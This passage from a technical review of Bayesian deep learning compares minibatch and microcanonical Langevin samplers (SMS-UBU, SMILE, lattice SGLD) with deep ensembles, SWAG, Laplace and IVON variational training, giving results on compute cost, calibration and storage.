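where $v$ is the velocity and $\gamma$ the friction. Each step of size $h$ has three parts. For half a step, the weights drift under friction and noise without any gradient, which has an exact solution (U). The gradient then changes the velocity by $-h\nabla U$ (B), and another half-step of drift follows (U). This symmetric order cancels the leading error from finite steps. With full gradients, halving $h$ divides the bias by four. With a fresh random minibatch at every step, it only halves the bias.

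SMS-UBU restores the faster rate. It splits the data at random into $N_m$ minibatches and uses them in the order $1,\dots,N_m$, then in reverse, before making a new split. Suppose two minibatches have gradient errors $+e$ and $-e$, and ignore friction and noise. The first minibatch gives the velocity an error of $-he$. The second corrects the velocity one step later, but by then the weights have drifted by $-h^2e$. In the reverse sweep the second minibatch comes first, so the velocity error is $+he$ and the weights drift back by $+h^2e$. Another forward sweep would have doubled the drift.

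Betancourt's symmetric sweep for HMC did not reduce computation, but SMS-UBU has no accept-or-reject test, so it can store weights after any minibatch.

Paulin and colleagues prove a bound of order $h^2\sqrt d$ on the bias for $d$ weights, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the samples would have to move to become posterior samples. The proof assumes that $U$ curves upwards everywhere, even when computed on a single minibatch, and that its curvature changes smoothly. One version of the bound also grows like $N_m^{5/2}$, where $N_m=300$ for 60,000 images in batches of 200.

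Because a neural network's $U$ does not curve upwards everywhere, Paulin and colleagues sample from a different distribution. They average SGD weights to find a point $w^*$ in a flat region, and then add a pull towards it:

$$U^*(w)=U(w)+\frac{\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2}{2\rho^2},\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{50}}\approx0.14 .$$

They also confine each weight to within $6\rho$ of its starting value and reflect it at the limits. The pull strongly affects weights that the data do not constrain. With a prior variance of 1, such a weight should have a variance of 1, but here its variance is about $1/51\approx0.02$.

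The theorem does not strictly cover the experiments even after this change. It requires a friction of at least $\sqrt{8M}$, where $M$ is the largest curvature. The pull and the prior alone make $M$ at least about 51, so the friction must be at least about 20, but the experiments used about 7.

On a one-dimensional normal distribution, the bias of SMS-UBU fell like $h^2$, as predicted, while SGHMC had a much larger bias and diverged at the largest step size. Drawing minibatches without replacement, with no backward sweep, did about as well as SMS-UBU, so the backward sweep may matter more for the proof than in practice. On a logistic regression with 60,000 images, a version with an accept-or-reject test needed steps 100 times smaller to reach essentially the same calibration.

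The recipe for neural networks was 15 epochs of ordinary training, 5 of weight averaging and 40 of sampling, so sampling took twice as many epochs as the first two stages combined. Four chains started around the same trained network settled at the same training loss, with $\hat R$ close to 1. This shows that the chains mixed well around one solution, but it gives no information about the rest of the posterior.

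Paulin and colleagues trained 64 networks on each of three tasks: classifying clothing (Fashion-MNIST), telling blonde from brown hair in photographs of celebrities (Celeb-A), and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks had between 0.9 and 1.6 million weights. The sampled ensembles were slightly more accurate than ordinary ensembles of the same size and clearly better on NLL and calibration error. On Fashion-MNIST, SGHMC and its cyclical version did worse than SMS-UBU with the same starting points and number of epochs, but some of the difference may be because only SMS-UBU had a pull towards $w^*$.

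They also trained a 73-million-weight convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. The table gives averages over four runs, each with a single starting point. Adaptive calibration error is a variant of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Adaptive calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.548 | 0.015 |
| Averaged weights | 89.4% | 0.562 | 0.014 |
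| SMS-UBU | 89.8% | 0.309 | 0.005 |

Sampling cut the NLL by almost half, but the comparison does not include temperature scaling. An NLL of 0.56 at 89% accuracy suggests the kind of overconfidence that temperature scaling usually reduces.

### Moving at constant energy

In HMC, the particle speeds up and slows down as it crosses the surface $U$. Microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo, which physicists developed for other sampling problems, keeps the speed fixed and lets the gradient change only the direction $u$, a vector of length 1:

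$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^{\top})\Bigl(\frac{-\nabla U(w)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dW\Bigr).$$

The matrix $I-uu^{\top}$ removes the part of any push along the direction of travel. With three weights, a particle moving along the first axis turns at 2 radians per unit of time if the gradient has size 4 and points along the second axis, but continues straight if the gradient points along the first.

The sampler keeps the total energy constant, and the energy function is chosen so that the positions visited at that energy follow the posterior. This holds for any noise level $\eta$, even zero, although some noise helps the chain reach new regions. HMC, by contrast, must keep redrawing its momentum to sample the right distribution.

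Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, started this sampler from trained networks. They left out the accept-or-reject test, which would force very small steps in a large network, and tuned the step size during warm-up until the variance of the energy error per weight matched a target that fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The sampler's usual initial step size is $\sqrt d$ for a network of $d$ weights. This is about 26 for 700 weights and would be unstable, so they used the optimiser's learning rate as the initial step size.

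Each chain in the microcanonical ensemble runs for 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning and then 10,000 steps of sampling, with two gradients per step. The main comparison was with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses the length of each trajectory automatically. NUTS often needs more than 90,000 gradients for warm-up alone, and the number varies from run to run. The microcanonical ensemble was up to ten times faster than NUTS-based methods, with equal or better predictions. Its fixed number of steps also makes parallel chains easier to schedule.

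Every gradient uses the whole dataset, so each chain makes 120,000 passes through it. On CIFAR-10, that would be as much computation as 600 ordinary training runs of 200 epochs.

### Replacing injected noise with gradient noise

In 2026 Sommer and colleagues adapted the microcanonical sampler to minibatches in a method called SMILE. It uses the minibatch gradient instead of the full gradient and drops the noise term $\eta\,dW$, so gradient noise is the only source of randomness. The microcanonical sampler has the same long-run distribution for any amount of noise, so in principle SMILE, unlike SGHMC, doesn't need to estimate the gradient noise and subtract it.

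This holds in continuous time if the noise is equally strong in every direction. If one weight has much noisier gradients than the others, the sampler becomes biased. Noise along an axis cannot turn a particle travelling along that axis, because the dynamics remove any push in the direction of travel. The particle therefore spends too much time moving along the noisiest axes.

This error can be larger than that of older samplers. On the ten-dimensional normal distribution described earlier, with noise that was unequal and correlated between weights, the squared bias was 0.502 for the plain minibatch version, 0.189 for SGLD and 0.0001 for the full-data sampler.

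The remedy is a preconditioner that rescales each weight by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its gradient noise, estimated with a running average over about 100 steps:

$$w_j'=\frac{\sqrt d\,\sigma_j}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}\,w_j .$$

For two weights with noise levels of 30 and 10, the factors are 1.34 and 0.45. The gradient with respect to $w_j'$ is the original gradient divided by the factor, so both noise levels become 22.4. The preconditioner reduced the squared bias on the hardest case from 0.502 to 0.055. Replacing the normal noise with heavier-tailed noise raised the squared bias to at most 0.126.

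The preconditioner ignores correlations between the noise in different weights. Sommer and colleagues also leave out the correction term $\Gamma$ to save computation, as preconditioned SGLD does.

The paper compared minibatch samplers with the full-data ensemble on small regression networks. On aerofoil noise measurements, the full-data ensemble had a log predictive density of 0.665. With the same number of steps but minibatches of 256, about a quarter of the training set, the preconditioned sampler reached 0.438 and SGHMC −0.176. The preconditioned sampler reached 0.633 when it made as many passes through the data as the full-data ensemble. The paper concludes that this closes the gap, but on building energy use the sampler still scored 2.02 against the ensemble's 2.20. Minibatches also save no computation when the number of passes is the same.

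#### The energy-based step size

With a constant step size, both minibatch versions diverged on a seven-layer residual network with 428,000 weights. Sommer and colleagues therefore added a rule that adjusts the step size as the chain runs. Exact dynamics would conserve energy, so the energy change $|\Delta E|$ in one step measures the numerical error. The rule fits a gamma distribution to the recent values of $|\Delta E|$ and compares each new value with it:

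- If the error is above the 98th percentile, the sampler returns to the previous weights and sets the momentum to zero.
- If the error is above about the 93rd percentile, the step size shrinks by 2%.
- If the error is below about the 3rd percentile, the step size grows by 2%.

The step size thus shrinks about twice as often as it grows. The sampler undid 1.8% of steps on an 18-layer residual network and 2.3% on a language model, close to the intended 2%, so the gamma distribution fits well. When the sampler could not undo steps, accuracy on the residual network was 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

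Undoing steps this way takes much less computation than a Metropolis–Hastings test. But it does not steer the chain towards the posterior, and it may keep the chain out of sharply curved regions, where energy errors are large.

#### Results on larger networks

The table shows test results for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, and for a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The first comparison used eight trained networks and 100 samples from each, and the second used four trained networks. LPPD is the log predictive density.

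| Method | ResNet-18: LPPD | Accuracy | Transformer: LPPD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | −0.986 | 76.9% |
| SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | −0.784 | 75.8% |
| SMILE, no preconditioner | −0.276 | 91.0% | – | – |
| SMILE, preconditioner | −0.260 | 91.4% | −0.771 | 77.3% |
| Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | −0.782 | 76.4% |

On the residual network, SMILE with the preconditioner was no better than cyclical SGLD, a method from 2020. The difference of 0.002 in LPPD is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Both clearly beat the deep ensemble. Sampling around a single trained network also improved the LPPD, from −0.439 to −0.355. These networks were fairly weak, so there may have been more errors for sampling to correct. A single one was 85.4% accurate, while Zamyatin and colleagues reported 94.1% for an 18-layer residual network trained differently.

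On the transformer, SMILE had the best scores but was sensitive to its initial step size. Its LPPD was −0.771 at a step size of 0.15 and −0.893 at 0.10, but it fell to −1.059 at 0.20, worse than the deep ensemble. SGHMC's LPPD stayed between −0.784 and −0.877 over a tenfold range of step sizes.

Results were more favourable for a small language model with 10.8 million weights, which predicted the next character in a modernised version of Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the perplexity, $e^{\mathrm{NLL}}$, which is roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Each figure averages samples from four chains. The corresponding deep ensembles of four networks had perplexities between 4.42 and 4.50.

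| Initial step size | SGHMC | SMILE, no preconditioner | SMILE, preconditioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.35 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 4.34 | 4.30 | 4.35 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 4.26 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| $2\times10^{-3}$ | 10.90 | 4.85 | 4.45 |

SGHMC had the best single score, but its predictions collapsed when the step size was ten times too large. At that step size, SMILE with the preconditioner was still slightly better than its deep ensemble (4.45 against 4.47), so it is safer for a user who cannot try many step sizes.

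Sampling took about 10% longer than training for the residual network and 2.6 times as long as training for the language model. Sommer and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, spending about half the training budget on sampling. They also caution that a high log predictive density does not show that a sampler has approximated the posterior faithfully.

### Repairs to the older Langevin samplers

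Other recent work corrects a particular fault in the Langevin samplers, and the corrections do not depend on a trained start. One fault is that SGLD becomes unstable with small minibatches, because a single very noisy gradient can throw the weights far away. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, make every weight move by exactly $+\sqrt\epsilon$ or $-\sqrt\epsilon$ at each step. The gradient affects only the probability of moving up:

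$$P\bigl(+\sqrt\epsilon\bigr)=\frac12-\frac{\sqrt\epsilon}{4}\,\nabla\tilde U_j(w).$$

The average move is the same as in SGLD, but gradient noise can no longer increase the size of a move. In the 1,000-point problem with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, SGLD's variance is 25% too large, while the formula above gives exactly the right variance. When the gradient is so large that the formula would give a probability below 0 or above 1, the sampler clips the probability, which introduces some bias. Clipping affects about 5% of steps at $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and about half of them at $10^{-4}$.

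On a linear regression with 20 weights, minibatches of 8 and the smaller of two step sizes, the KL divergence from the true posterior was 0.20 for the lattice sampler and 0.48 for SGLD. The lattice sampler reached the same accuracy as SGLD with minibatches about half the size. Its advantage was less consistent on a logistic regression with 31 weights. With one example per minibatch and the largest step size, SGLD diverged and the lattice sampler did not, but SGLD was more accurate at a medium step size with minibatches of 8 or more.

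Mensch and colleagues also sampled a small classifier of film reviews that took its inputs from a frozen language model. SGLD lost accuracy with small minibatches, but the lattice sampler did not. SGLD with large gradients clipped was almost as robust as the lattice sampler at small step sizes, but had worse NLL and calibration when the step size was 20 times larger.

Preconditioned SGLD samples the wrong distribution when it leaves out $\Gamma$. Rajpal and colleagues avoid this term by giving all the network's weights the same step size, which shrinks when recent gradients are large and stays between fixed limits. They also weight each sample by its step size. In the earlier example of two equally probable regions, the chain spends a third of its time in the region where its steps are twice as large. This weighting restores the balance, since $\tfrac13\times2=\tfrac23\times1$. The remaining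 bias is proportional to the step size.

On an MNIST network with a normal prior, the adaptive sampler had an NLL of 0.193, against 0.192 for SGLD. With a horseshoe prior, which pushes most weights towards zero but allows a few large ones, its NLL was 0.080, against 0.086 for SGLD. Rajpal and colleagues attribute the gain to the sharply curved regions that the horseshoe prior creates. A single step size cannot help when some weights need much smaller steps than others throughout the posterior.

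The remaining fault concerns the accept-or-reject test that the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) adds to Langevin dynamics. Running the algorithm on minibatches makes it practical for large datasets. Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2026) explain in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* that the minibatch version samples from a substitute posterior that uses only part of the information in the data. In the 1,000-point problem, a posterior with the information of only 100 points would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.032.

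Bieringer and colleagues add a simple correction term to the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance test. With this correction, the distribution being sampled gets closer to the true posterior as the dataset grows, and each step still needs only a minibatch. For regression with deep networks, they prove that the corrected distribution concentrates around the true function at the best possible rate. For networks with one hidden layer, they also analyse how often regions of high posterior probability contain the true function. A simulation with many weights supported the theory.

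## Sampling against deep ensembles at equal cost, 2020–2026

Samplers that start from trained networks usually predict better than a deep ensemble with the same number of networks, but they also use more computation. If sampling from a network takes as long as training it, the same computation can either train 20 networks or train ten and run a chain from each. The chains are worth running only if they improve predictions more than the ten additional networks would.

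Wilson and Izmailov proposed an early way to combine the two in 2020. Their method, MultiSWAG, trains $K$ networks independently, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each one, and averages predictions over draws from all the Gaussians:

$$q(w)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}N\bigl(w;\,\bar w_k,\Sigma_k\bigr).$$

As the covariances $\Sigma_k$ shrink to zero, MultiSWAG turns into an ordinary ensemble of $K$ weight-averaged networks.

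### One chain against 35 networks

Sommer and Rügamer make the boldest case for sampling in their May 2026 position paper. They argue that because sampling now takes about as long as training, researchers should work on samplers instead of refining variational and Laplace approximations.

Their own test used 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, or about 700 weights. They ran each method on ten CPU cores with three random seeds. A single chain of 1,000 samples had a higher log predictive density than variational inference, the Laplace approximation and a deep ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble needed 35 networks to match the chain, and training them took longer than running the chain.

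The time difference is plausible. If each core trains one network at a time, 35 networks take four rounds, while one chain occupies one core for about as long as two rounds. The chain is slower at prediction time because each new input has to pass through 1,000 networks instead of 35, but this hardly matters with 700 weights.

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, found that the log predictive density levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, both on the aerofoil data and for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. They take this as a sign that samplers can recover an approximate posterior in practice. This is weak evidence, because the predictions of deep ensembles also level off as members are added, whether or not those members represent the posterior.

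### Gaussians around ten networks

Jordahn and colleagues found that the benefit of adding local Gaussians to an ensemble disappeared as the ensemble grew, though they had expected an improvement at any size. They tested five settings: a small and a large wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the small one on CIFAR-100, a small transformer that classifies sentences from film reviews, and a graph network that predicts molecular energies. In each setting they trained 30 networks and drew 30 random ensembles of each size from them.

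The table gives each method's average rank by log predictive density, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The last column is a Laplace approximation refined by a normalizing flow, a learned invertible transformation that reshapes the Gaussian to better match the posterior.

| Networks | Plain | Averaged weights | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
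| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Ranks exaggerate the differences, however. With ten members, the plain ensemble had a log predictive density of −0.143 on CIFAR-10 with the small network, against −0.145 for SWAG, and −0.770 on CIFAR-100, against −0.782 for SWAG. SWAG was better on the molecules, at 3.386 against 3.356, but simply averaging each member's weights was better still, at 3.421.

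The Gaussians kept a small AUROC advantage in detecting unfamiliar data even at 10 and 20 members, which agrees with Wilson and Izmailov's earlier work. But their log predictive density on familiar data was lower. The best detection method also varied between datasets, so a user would have to find out which one to use.

### The same training budget

Jordahn and colleagues compared ensembles with the same number of members, which favours the Gaussians because SWAG trains each network for longer to collect its statistics. Their results can also be used to compare adding SWAG to one network with training a second network, which is closer to equal compute. The table gives the log predictive density.

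| Setting | One network | One network with SWAG | Two networks | Extra training for SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | −0.222 | −0.180 | −0.175 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | −0.215 | −0.146 | −0.161 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.885 | 100% |
| Film reviews | −0.412 | −0.401 | −0.397 | 100% |
| Molecules | 3.091 | 3.152 | 3.268 | 15% |

When SWAG took as much training as a second network, the second network helped more. On the large network, SWAG helped more than a second network while using an eighth of the computation. On the molecules, SWAG gave about a third of the benefit of a second network for 15% of the computation.

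The last column leaves out the computation used to search for SWAG's learning rate. Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 rates for every network, or 30 on the molecules. The search took as much computation as training 2.6 more networks for the large network, and 21 more for the small ones. SWAG therefore saves computation only if the user can reuse a learning rate that already works.

When Sommer and colleagues tested their samplers on a small language model, sampling took 2.6 times as long as training, so training one network and sampling a chain took about as long as training 3.6 networks. A deep ensemble of four, which took roughly as long, had a perplexity of 4.45, clearly better than the best single chain's 4.72.

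Sampling probably predicts better than a plain ensemble with the same computing time on Sommer and colleagues' 18-layer residual network. Eight networks with chains took about as long as 17 plain networks, and the best chains raised the log predictive density from the plain ensemble's −0.303 to about −0.26. Sommer and colleagues did not train an ensemble of 17, but in Jordahn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, doubling a plain ensemble from five members to ten, or from ten to 20, lowered the negative log-likelihood by only 3 to 7%. A similar gain here would raise the plain ensemble to between −0.29 and −0.28, about the same as SGHMC but worse than cyclical SGLD and SMILE.

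Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, compared methods at equal running time on 1,200 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 7. Each method made about 170 passes through the data, with chains or networks running in parallel. Their samplers compute gradients on all the data.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 10 networks | 92.4% | 0.246 |
| HMC on the full posterior | 78.4% | 1.273 |
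| HMC anchored to a trained network | 93.0% | 0.233 |
| HMC, long reference run | 93.6% | 0.222 |

HMC failed badly when it had to find the posterior from random weights in the time it takes to train an ensemble. The anchored version replaces the prior with a normal distribution centred on a trained network, with a tenth of the original variance. This restored the accuracy, but the training data now enter both the prior and the likelihood, so the chain no longer samples the original posterior. The reported number of passes is the same for the anchored and unanchored runs, so the anchored figure apparently leaves out training the anchor, which would roughly double the time.

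The anchored chains also reproduced the reference run's disagreement between networks much better than the ensemble did. On misclassified images, the part of the entropy that measures disagreement was 0.41 nats for the reference, 0.27 for the anchored chains and 0.06 for the ensemble. The chains and the ensemble differed less when a small classifier used such uncertainty measures to predict which outputs were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.885 for the chains and 0.855 for the ensemble.

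### Why the two sides disagree

Jordahn and colleagues did not test a Markov chain sampler, but their results suggest that the Gaussians were the problem. They multiplied all the covariances by a factor between 0.001 and 1, and in nearly every case a smaller Gaussian predicted better than the fitted one. On CIFAR-10, SWAG Gaussians of intermediate size beat the plain ensemble with five or ten members. This is consistent with exploration around each solution being helpful but the fitted Gaussians extending into regions where networks predict badly. A sampler can follow a curved region of good networks that a Gaussian would overshoot. However, they chose the best factor using the test data, so the measured gain is optimistic.

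Other faults are less likely. Jordahn and colleagues found that predictions stopped improving at 200 draws. They also fitted a separate weight for each ensemble member on held-out data, and the weights were almost exactly equal.

Tuning explains another part of the disagreement. Jordahn and colleagues tuned each Gaussian to give a single network the best held-out log predictive density. This calibrates each network by itself, so an average of several tends to be underconfident. On CIFAR-100, SWAG cut the ECE of a single network from 0.066 to 0.020, but with ten networks its ECE was 0.073, compared with 0.044 for the plain ensemble. Tuning the ensemble as a whole or temperature scaling its averaged predictions might remove much of this disadvantage, but the published comparison includes neither.

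The effect of network size is harder to judge. Kobialka and colleagues found that samplers in narrow networks stayed in separate regions, while in wider ones the distributions of individual weights merged and resembled the prior. Wide layers also make it less likely that every neuron switches off, which makes the gradient vanish and leaves the sampler stuck. In a simple network with one hidden layer, a positive input and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, the probability of this is $2^{-M}$ for $M$ neurons, or 6% for four neurons and 0.0015% for 16.

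A chain of fixed length explores a smaller part of a larger posterior, even though these findings suggest that larger networks should be easier to sample. The aerofoil chain had about 700 weights and could compute each gradient on all the data, whereas the chains on the 18-layer residual network had 11.2 million weights and took 15,000 minibatch steps. The 35-to-1 result is therefore a poor predictor of how sampling would perform for an image classifier.

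### Storing samples and predicting with them

Besides training the networks, a user has to store them and run each one for every prediction. The table compares published settings. Its first four rows are for Jordahn and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network, trained for 100 passes through the data.

| Method | Passes through the training data | Stored copies of the weights | Forward passes per prediction |
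|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten last-layer Laplace fits | about 1,010 | 10, plus a covariance matrix each | 10, with the last layer repeated |
| Ten SWAG Gaussians | 2,000, or 22,000 with the learning-rate search | about 1,000 | 200 |
| SMILE, 18-layer residual network, 8 chains | 8 training runs plus about 1,200 | 800 | 800 |
| One chain, aerofoil network | 1 training run plus sampling | 1,000 | 1,000 |

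SWAG needs additional computation at prediction time because each draw combines about 100 stored copies of the weights. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with one network, even when ten cores share the work. They call this the main practical obstacle once sampling itself is efficient.

The usual remedy is thinning, which keeps only every $m$-th sample. Sommer and colleagues kept one sample in 100, leaving 100 per chain. Sommer and Rügamer object that thinning discards information indiscriminately, and recommend saving most or all samples to disk and choosing later which to use. A forecast of the mean may need few samples, while an estimate of a rare event needs many.

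Thinning loses less precision when successive samples are similar. If the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.98 and falls geometrically with distance, the average of 10,000 samples is about as precise as the average of 101 independent ones. Keeping every hundredth sample leaves 100 samples worth about 77 independent ones, which loses about a quarter of the precision but saves 99% of the storage and prediction time. Storing every sample can also take a lot of space. One copy of the 18-layer residual network takes about 45 megabytes, so the 800 thinned samples take 36 gigabytes and the full set would take 3.6 terabytes.

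Distillation shrinks the set of samples more carefully, using an optimisation step after sampling to find a smaller set that preserves the predictions. Possible methods include choosing and reweighting the most informative samples, testing sequentially whether another sample is worth adding, and training a generative model that produces new weight settings. Sommer and Rügamer present distillation as a research direction and report no results of their own. A deep ensemble could be compressed too, so a fair test would give both methods the same number of forward passes.

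### Weak baselines and unstable rankings

Sommer and Rügamer support their position with a table of published experiments in which sampling mostly matches or beats optimised baselines. They chose the experiments themselves, and two of the three on images come from their own group. The table's CIFAR-10 baseline is a deep ensemble of eight 18-layer residual networks with 90.0% accuracy, while Zamyatin and colleagues reached 95.2% with four networks of that depth. Jordahn and colleagues' plain ensemble of ten small wide networks reached 95.3%, and its log predictive density of −0.143 was far better than the best sampled result on the residual network.

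Some of the measured gain from sampling may come from further training. A SMILE chain raised the single residual network's accuracy from 85.4% to 88.6%, but in the same comparison a Laplace approximation reached 89.2% after 300 epochs of training. A Laplace approximation normally changes accuracy very little, so the network it was built on was probably much more accurate than the one the samplers started from.

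Differences in data augmentation make the comparison even harder. Jordahn and colleagues trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, which raises accuracy, whereas Paulin and colleagues used no augmentation in their 73-million-weight experiment. The published comparisons provide little evidence about whether sampling would improve a network that already reaches 95% accuracy.

A ranking can also change with the dataset and the number of training examples. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on one artificial and four real regression datasets: a single network, test-time dropout, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop, deep ensembles and conformal prediction, which builds intervals from errors on held-out data. For each training size from 30 to 500, they drew 50 random training sets and trained every method on each. They scored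 the predictions by the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb 1[z\ge y]\bigr)^2dz ,$$

where $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution and $y$ the outcome. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single value the score equals the absolute error.

The table gives the estimated probability that dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble. Dashes mark datasets that were too small.

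| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Building energy use | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the building data, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. Even a well-supported ranking may not hold in a repeat experiment. On the artificial data with 50 examples, the average gap was 0.015, and Zhan and colleagues calculate that one new experiment would produce the same winner 72% of the time.

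The probabilities in the table are probably too close to 0 and 1, because all 50 runs share one test set and their training sets overlap. For the concrete data, two random draws of 500 from the 721 available examples have about 350 in common. The ensembles also seem to have overfitted. With 500 training examples from the concrete data, their 90% prediction intervals contained the true value only 39% of the time, against 59% for dropout, so dropout may have done better partly because it regularises the network.

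Zhan and colleagues included no Markov chain sampler, so their results do not contradict Sommer and Rügamer. They do show how much a comparison on small regression data can depend on the dataset. The aerofoil test had more training data than any of these runs, but it used only one dataset and three seeds. The number of ensemble members needed to match a chain could be very different on another dataset.

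## Large networks and language models, 2021–2026

Saving hundreds of samples is practical for a network with a few million weights but not for a language model. At two bytes per weight, 800 samples of a model with 7 billion weights would fill about 11 terabytes, and each prediction would need 800 passes through the model. Researchers working at this scale have either made variational training about as fast as ordinary training, or frozen most of the weights and put a distribution on the rest.

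### Natural gradients and VOGN

Bayes by Backprop adjusts each weight's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ by ordinary gradient descent. Raising a mean by 0.01 barely changes a distribution with $\sigma=1$, but it moves one with $\sigma=0.001$ by ten standard deviations. Natural-gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much the distribution changes. For independent normal weights and a step size $\rho$, the update is

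$$\frac1{\sigma^2}\leftarrow\frac{1-\rho}{\sigma^2}+\rho\,\mathbb E_q[U''],\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu-\rho\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb E_q[U'],$$

where $U'$ and $U''$ are the slope and curvature of $U$ in the direction of that weight. The precision moves towards the average curvature, its value at the optimum of the evidence lower bound. In the 1,000-point problem, a single step with $\rho=1$ gives the exact posterior from any starting point.

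According to *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Khan and colleagues built an optimiser on this idea in 2018, and Osawa and colleagues used a variant called VOGN on ImageNet in 2019. VOGN estimates the curvature by squaring each example's gradient and then averaging the squares over the minibatch. Averaging before squaring would give a much smaller estimate near a minimum, where the gradients of different examples nearly cancel. With 100 examples, the squared average is about 100 times smaller than the average of the squares, and a $\sigma$ computed from it would be about ten times too large. A 20-layer residual network trained using the squared average reached 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.4% with per-example squares.

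Deep-learning software normally returns only the average gradient, so VOGN needs extra computation. VOGN took 0.68 hours to train that network, compared with 0.38 hours for SGD.

### How IVON gets a variance from an optimiser

IVON (improved variational online Newton) avoids the per-example gradients by using the noise that variational training adds anyway. If a weight lands above its mean and its gradient rises as a result, the loss curves upwards in that direction. With $\theta=m+\sigma\varepsilon$ for the sampled weight and $\hat g$ for the minibatch gradient of the average loss at $\theta$, the curvature estimate is

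$$\hat h=\hat g\,\frac{\theta-m}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the 1,000-point problem with all the data in the batch, the average loss has a curvature of 1. If $m$ is at the centre, the curvature estimate is $\hat h=\varepsilon^2$, which averages 1. If $m$ is 0.02 above the centre and $\sigma=0.032$, a draw of $\varepsilon=-0.3$ gives $\hat h=-0.10$. Single estimates are noisy and sometimes negative. This would be a problem because they are used to compute a variance, which must be positive.

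The table compares IVON with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. It omits the correction that both apply in the first steps to compensate for their averages starting at zero.

| Step | Adam | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at which the gradient is computed | $w$ | $\theta=m+\sigma\varepsilon$ |
| Average gradient | $g\leftarrow\beta_1g+(1-\beta_1)\hat g$ | the same |
| Scale | $v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)\hat g^2$ | $h\leftarrow\beta_2h+(1-\beta_2)\hat h+c$ |
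| Weight update | $w\leftarrow w-\ell\,g/(\sqrt v+10^{-8})$ | $m\leftarrow m-\ell\,(g+\delta m)/(h+\delta)$ |
| Standard deviation | none | $\sigma=1/\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}$ |

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay and $c=\tfrac12(1-\beta_2)^2(h-\hat h)^2/(h+\delta)$. The term $c$ keeps the variance positive because the update multiplies $h+\delta$ by $1+x+x^2/2$, where $x=(1-\beta_2)(\hat h-h)/(h+\delta)$, and this factor is always at least one half.

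The variance takes almost no extra computation, because $h$ is already used to set the step size for each weight. Since $h$ estimates the curvature of the average loss and $\delta$ is the prior's contribution, $N(h+\delta)$ estimates the curvature of $U$, and its inverse is the variance. Replacing $N$ with a larger number would narrow the distribution, as a cold posterior does. The IVON experiments mostly kept $N$, except when fine-tuning on small datasets, whereas many earlier variational networks that predicted well were trained with less weight on the KL term.

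### IVON on ImageNet and GPT-2

The table gives results for a 50-layer residual network with 26 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 200 epochs. AdamW is Adam with a separate weight-decay step.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 sampled networks | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

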